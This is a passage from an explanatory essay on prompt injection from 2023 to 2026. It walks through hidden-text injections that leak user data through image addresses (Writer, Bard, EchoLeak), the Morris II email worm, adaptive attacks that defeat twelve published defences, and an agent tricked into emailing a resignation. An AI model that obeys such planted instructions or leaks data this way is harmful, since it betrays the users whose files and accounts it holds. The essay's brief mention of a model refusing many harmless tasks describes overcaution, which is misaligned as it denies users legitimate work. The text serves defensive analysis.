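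Some companies took longer to understand the risk. Writer.com sold what it called a secure AI platform, which could summarise web pages and answer questions about a customer's private documents. Greshake and the security firm PromptArmor hid a prompt injection on a web page in white text on a white background. When a user asked for a summary of that page, Writer's chatbot added an invisible image whose address contained 50 characters from the user's uploaded files.

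They reported this to Writer on 29 November 2023, with a video. According to Willison, the company replied on 5 December that it did "not consider this to be a security issue", because real customer accounts had no access to websites. Willison called the reply "a huge failure". By 18 December, three days after he wrote about the attack, Writer appeared to have closed the leak.

Writer had restricted where its chatbot could load images from, but its list of allowed addresses included all of CloudFront, an Amazon service on which anyone can host files. Google had made a similar mistake with Bard, which loaded images only from Google's own addresses, but Google lets anyone run small programs at one of them. A finding from that autumn showed that a shared Google document could make Bard leak a user's earlier conversation through an image. Rehberger credits Greshake as a collaborator on the finding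 in Embrace The Red's *New Important Instructions*. Google said it had fixed the problem.

OpenAI began checking image addresses in ChatGPT in December 2023, eight months after Samoilenko described the leak. Willison thought the fix was "half-baked", partly because it didn't yet cover the iPhone app. Blocking the image route stops data from leaking that way even when an injection succeeds, but it doesn't make the model harder to hijack. A hijacked model can still give the user a false summary or send data through a route nobody has thought to block.

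The forecast of worms got its first substantial test in March 2024 with Morris II, which Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi named after a program that spread across the early internet in 1988. It attacked email assistants that search old messages for context before drafting a reply. A hostile email sits in the mailbox until the assistant retrieves it, and then makes the model copy the injection into its reply, along with private data if the attacker wants it. The recipient's assistant stores that reply, and the process can start again.

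The researchers tested Morris II with Gemini Pro, GPT-4 and LLaVA, an open model that also reads images, and measured how well it copied itself. Greshake's mock worm had stopped after the first assistant forwarded the message, so these tests covered the part of the forecast that his demonstration had left out. But the researchers ran Morris II only on assistants they had set up themselves, so the tests could not show how far such a worm would spread among real mailboxes with spam filters and different software.

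## 2025 and 2026: what happened when agents came into wide use

By October 2025 Greshake was working on the chip company NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks AI systems before they go into production. NVIDIA's author page for him lists two posts from that autumn. Both present the team's advice, so some sentences may not be his.

Greshake co-wrote *Practical LLM Security Advice from the NVIDIA AI Red Team*, which NVIDIA published on 2 October. It covers three common flaws, the most serious of which is running code written by a model without isolating it properly. For example, a developer might have an LLM write Python to analyse data, then pass the code straight to a function that executes it. An attacker who hijacks the model can then run arbitrary code. The team advised developers to let the model choose only from a fixed list of permitted functions, and to use a sandbox if an application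 has to run generated code.

The second flaw was in applications that search a store of documents and add the results to the context window. Some showed users documents they had no right to read. Others let almost anyone add text to the store, for example by sending an email. NVIDIA acknowledged that this is hard to fix, because people want summaries of their email, and suggested keeping outside email separate or letting users search only their own organisation's documents. The third flaw was the image trick, which sends private data out in an image's web address. The red team was still finding it two years after Rehberger wrote about it.

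The November post, NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems*, explains why filtering the code isn't enough. PandasAI, an open-source library, turns questions about data into Python and runs it. Its maintainers had blocked dangerous operations, but the red team reached them through other libraries that the permitted ones had loaded. NVIDIA reported this in June 2024, the maintainers released a fix in July, and by November NVIDIA had found ways around the fix. NVIDIA concluded that "containment is the only scalable solution". It also recommended its own toolkit, but the argument applies to any sandbox.

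This mostly applies Greshake's 2023 view. The Black Hat talk had already listed sandboxing as a defence. The tone has changed from "there can be no mitigation" to "the fix here is clear", but the two statements are about different problems. A sandbox can stop a hijacked model from taking over the server, but it doesn't make the model harder to hijack. If an assistant is allowed to send email, a sandbox around its code also won't stop it from sending private data to the wrong person.

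### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Developers often tested their defences against a fixed list of known injections, and many reported that almost none got through. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

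Their automated attacks worked in a loop. A program proposed an injection, scored how close it came to working, and used the score to write a better one. The team also held a contest in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand. Two of the twelve defences were mainly meant to stop users from talking a model out of its own rules. For most of the others, the results were as follows:

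| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by its source | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate model looks for injections | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate model looks for injections | 71% |
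| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded against the first two as little as 1% of the time, and against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time.

MELON, the cleverest of these, runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the model makes the same tool calls, it is probably following instructions in the returned text. Once the attacking program had a description of this method, it soon produced injections instructing the model to behave normally when it was only summarising.

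These results support the 2023 paper's pessimism about training, filters and supervisor models, but the test was severe. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and gave their program the detectors' confidence scores as feedback, which someone emailing a stranger's assistant wouldn't normally have. They tested whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it would be, and still thought detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. They also found that people were better at breaking the defences than programs. On a selected set of cases, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants together succeeded in every case.

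### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which was not among the twelve, is designed on the assumption that untrusted text may hijack a model that reads it. It restricts what can happen next.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the flaw in his two-model design that CaMeL fixes. When a user asks an assistant to email Bob a document at the address in the meeting notes, the quarantined model reads the notes and returns the address. An injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead, and the privileged model then sends the document there, although it never read the injection.

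In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the whole task as a short program before any untrusted text arrives. The program might get the notes, have the quarantined model extract the address, fetch the document and email it to that address. Special software runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Before sending the email, it checks rules, such as requiring the user's approval for any address that came from untrusted text.

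*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting guarantee control-flow integrity. The assistant can make only the tool calls that the program provides for, and the program depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted text can't add a step, but it can make a summary false and, if the program has branches, affect which one it takes. CaMeL's developers wrote that prompt injection was not fully solved. Someone has to write and maintain the rules, and users who receive too many approval requests may start approving everything.

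With CaMeL's guarantee, models complete far fewer tasks. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested CaMeL on 15 models that anyone can download, most of them small, using AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. Of 13,935 attacks, 20 succeeded, 17 of them on a single model, compared with about one in six when the models had no defence. But without attacks, the models completed 24.9% of their tasks with CaMeL, compared with 59.4% without it. CaMeL also more than tripled the number of tokens they used.

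Much of the loss in usefulness came from small models that couldn't write a working program. One of them failed in 68% of its runs. Xu and colleagues' own system, CapLite, doesn't require the model to write a program. It blocked every attack but completed 28.1% of tasks, so removing the need to write a program did not recover much of the lost usefulness.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL hinders stronger models less. They tested five models on a benchmark of professional tasks that several agents carry out together. With CaMeL, the share of completed tasks fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. An agent using CaMeL can take only the steps it planned for in advance, whereas an ordinary agent can add a step when a result shows that it needs one.

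The guarantee also covers only one agent at a time. In one of their experiments, a user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A second agent fetched the applicants' details from a database that contained an injection. Both agents treated the text as untrusted data. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to a third agent, which took the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent sent Julie the summary and also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

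The researchers fixed this by passing untrusted text between agents separately from instructions. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the extended version. These are good results on a fixed set of attacks, but the structural argument is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on how persuasive the injection is.

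### Newer models resist more attacks

In the same experiment, attacks on models without CaMeL succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Fable 5. None of the 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 worked.

In 2022, Perez and Ribeiro had found that attacks worked better on stronger models. Xu and colleagues found the same in two families of small models. The newest large models no longer fit this pattern, probably because their developers have trained them to resist injections. This weakens the assumption in the 2023 paper that an attacker can always get a model to obey an instruction it understands.

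It doesn't refute that assumption, because these attacks were not adaptive. Peters-Gill and colleagues warned that GPT-5.5's score may reflect the choice of attacks. They cited a larger test in which people using adaptive attacks had some success against every leading model. Fable 5 also refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks. The researchers suspected that it associated the test environment with attacks.

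Anthropic publishes more demanding tests in its system cards, the documents it releases with new models. VentureBeat reported the February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attacks worked. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 attempts allowed, the success rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards.

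If every attempt had had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly have succeeded in every case. So some cases were probably much harder to attack than others, and repeated attempts helped a great deal, but less than they would have if the chance had been the same each time.

Opus 4.8 followed in May. VentureBeat reported that an adaptive attack by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, and that safeguards reduced this to 2.09%. The model did considerably worse in a browser. The coding figure is higher than in February, possibly because the attack was stronger.

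In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 was much better at resisting prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on its browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a more general Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong review of Anthropic's September system card, noted a further improvement in resistance to indirect injection.

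These are real gains, but calling the problem "solved" overstates them. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of those a browser agent encounters, a true attack success rate of 2.3% would produce no successful attacks in about one such test in twenty.

### What OpenAI and Britain's cybersecurity agency concede

In October 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with an agent that can click and type on websites, including ones where the user is logged in. Security researchers soon showed that a few words in a Google Doc could manipulate the agent, Fortune (2025) reported. Brave, which makes a competing browser, warned that all AI browsers were vulnerable to such attacks.

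On 22 December 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company compared the problem to online scams and expected to work on it for years.

OpenAI had trained an LLM to attack the agent. This attacker could test an injection in a simulator, see how the agent reasoned about it and improve the injection before using it. In one test, it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

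OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the attacks it had found and released the new version to all Atlas users. This is more promising than training on a fixed list of attacks. Nasr and colleagues noted that image recognition models had become meaningfully resistant only when developers kept generating new attacks against them during training, and even then only to the kinds of attack the developers had used.

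Atlas also asks for confirmation before certain actions, such as sending an email or buying something, and has a mode that keeps the agent logged out of the user's accounts. OpenAI advised users to check each confirmation carefully and to avoid broad requests, such as asking the agent to deal with all their email. The advice is sensible, but it rules out some of the work people would most like an agent to do.

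Two weeks earlier, David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had written that prompt injection might never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. He called an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy" because developers can't fix it as they can an ordinary confused deputy. He wrote that developers who let an LLM call tools should plan for the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to those tools, and that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for an LLM.

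This is close to Greshake's position in 2023. David C also recommended a rule, from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email would therefore be unable to open the user's private files or send messages on the user's behalf. He thanked Rehberger for discussions, so the post isn't entirely independent confirmation, but it shows that a government agency had accepted the argument.

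### Demonstrations and real use

Greshake's group had been unable to test Microsoft 365 Copilot. In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Copilot that required only sending the user an email with hidden instructions. If the user later asked a question for which the email seemed relevant, Copilot retrieved it and followed the instructions. It then leaked private data through an image request, without a click from the user. Microsoft had restricted where images could come from, but the researchers sent the request through one of Microsoft's own services. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

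Researchers developed EchoLeak and the Atlas attacks, but there is also evidence that people have used injections for their own benefit. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ. They looked for text that software could extract but a human reader wouldn't notice, such as white text on a white background or letters one point high, and found hidden injections in about 1% of the résumés. That share rose sharply at times in 2024 and fell slightly in the most recent year, although the number of résumés with injections kept growing because there were more résumés overall.

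But more than 90% of these injections contained no instructions. Most of these applicants had added extra skills or invented experience in hidden text, a trick that could also fool older software that just counts keywords. If only hidden instructions count as prompt injection, the study found fewer than about 200 cases, or one in a thousand résumés. The study counted attempts, so it doesn't show that anyone got an interview this way.

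Zhang and colleagues also mention academics who hid instructions in their papers in 2025 to influence peer review. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite evidence of injections on public web pages. So people do use the technique outside research, but the harm documented in these cases is modest. Applicants and academics tried to gain an unfair advantage, and employers and journals had to look for hidden text. This is much less serious than the worms and botnets that Greshake and his co-authors listed in 2023 as future attacks.

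A lack of known victims is only weak evidence that the risk is small. When data leaves through an image address, the user may see only a picture that fails to load, and the victim's company might never investigate.

### Safeguards and missing controls

Companies added protections as they released agents. Atlas had confirmation steps and a logged-out mode, and Anthropic measured how much its safeguards reduced successful attacks. For coding agents, which "perform arbitrary code execution by design", NVIDIA recommended a sandbox with its own operating-system kernel. It also recommended requiring fresh approval each time an agent needs to do something the sandbox forbids, rather than approving the action once and letting the agent repeat it.

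Many organisations hadn't got that far. In mid-2026, NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* described what its red team had found in six months of testing agents. The agents the team managed to exploit usually had the same problems. Some held one employee's credentials but took requests from anyone on the internal network. Others could run any command, connect to any address on the internet, or read stored passwords and access keys. The most common safeguard was an instruction telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model checking the first, and the team regularly got past both.

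The flaws NVIDIA found are good evidence for Greshake's complaint that companies were deploying these systems faster than they could secure them. Restricting access, blocking unnecessary connections and protecting passwords are ordinary security measures that don't require a solution to prompt injection. But NVIDIA didn't report what share of the agents had each flaw, and because its team tests systems before they reach production, some of the flaws may never have reached users.

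The controls helped when companies used them. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to test. Where a company had blocked outside connections, the red team had to work through the agent itself, which was slower and less reliable. In some cases the team still got credentials, because the agent could read them and eventually revealed them in the chat.
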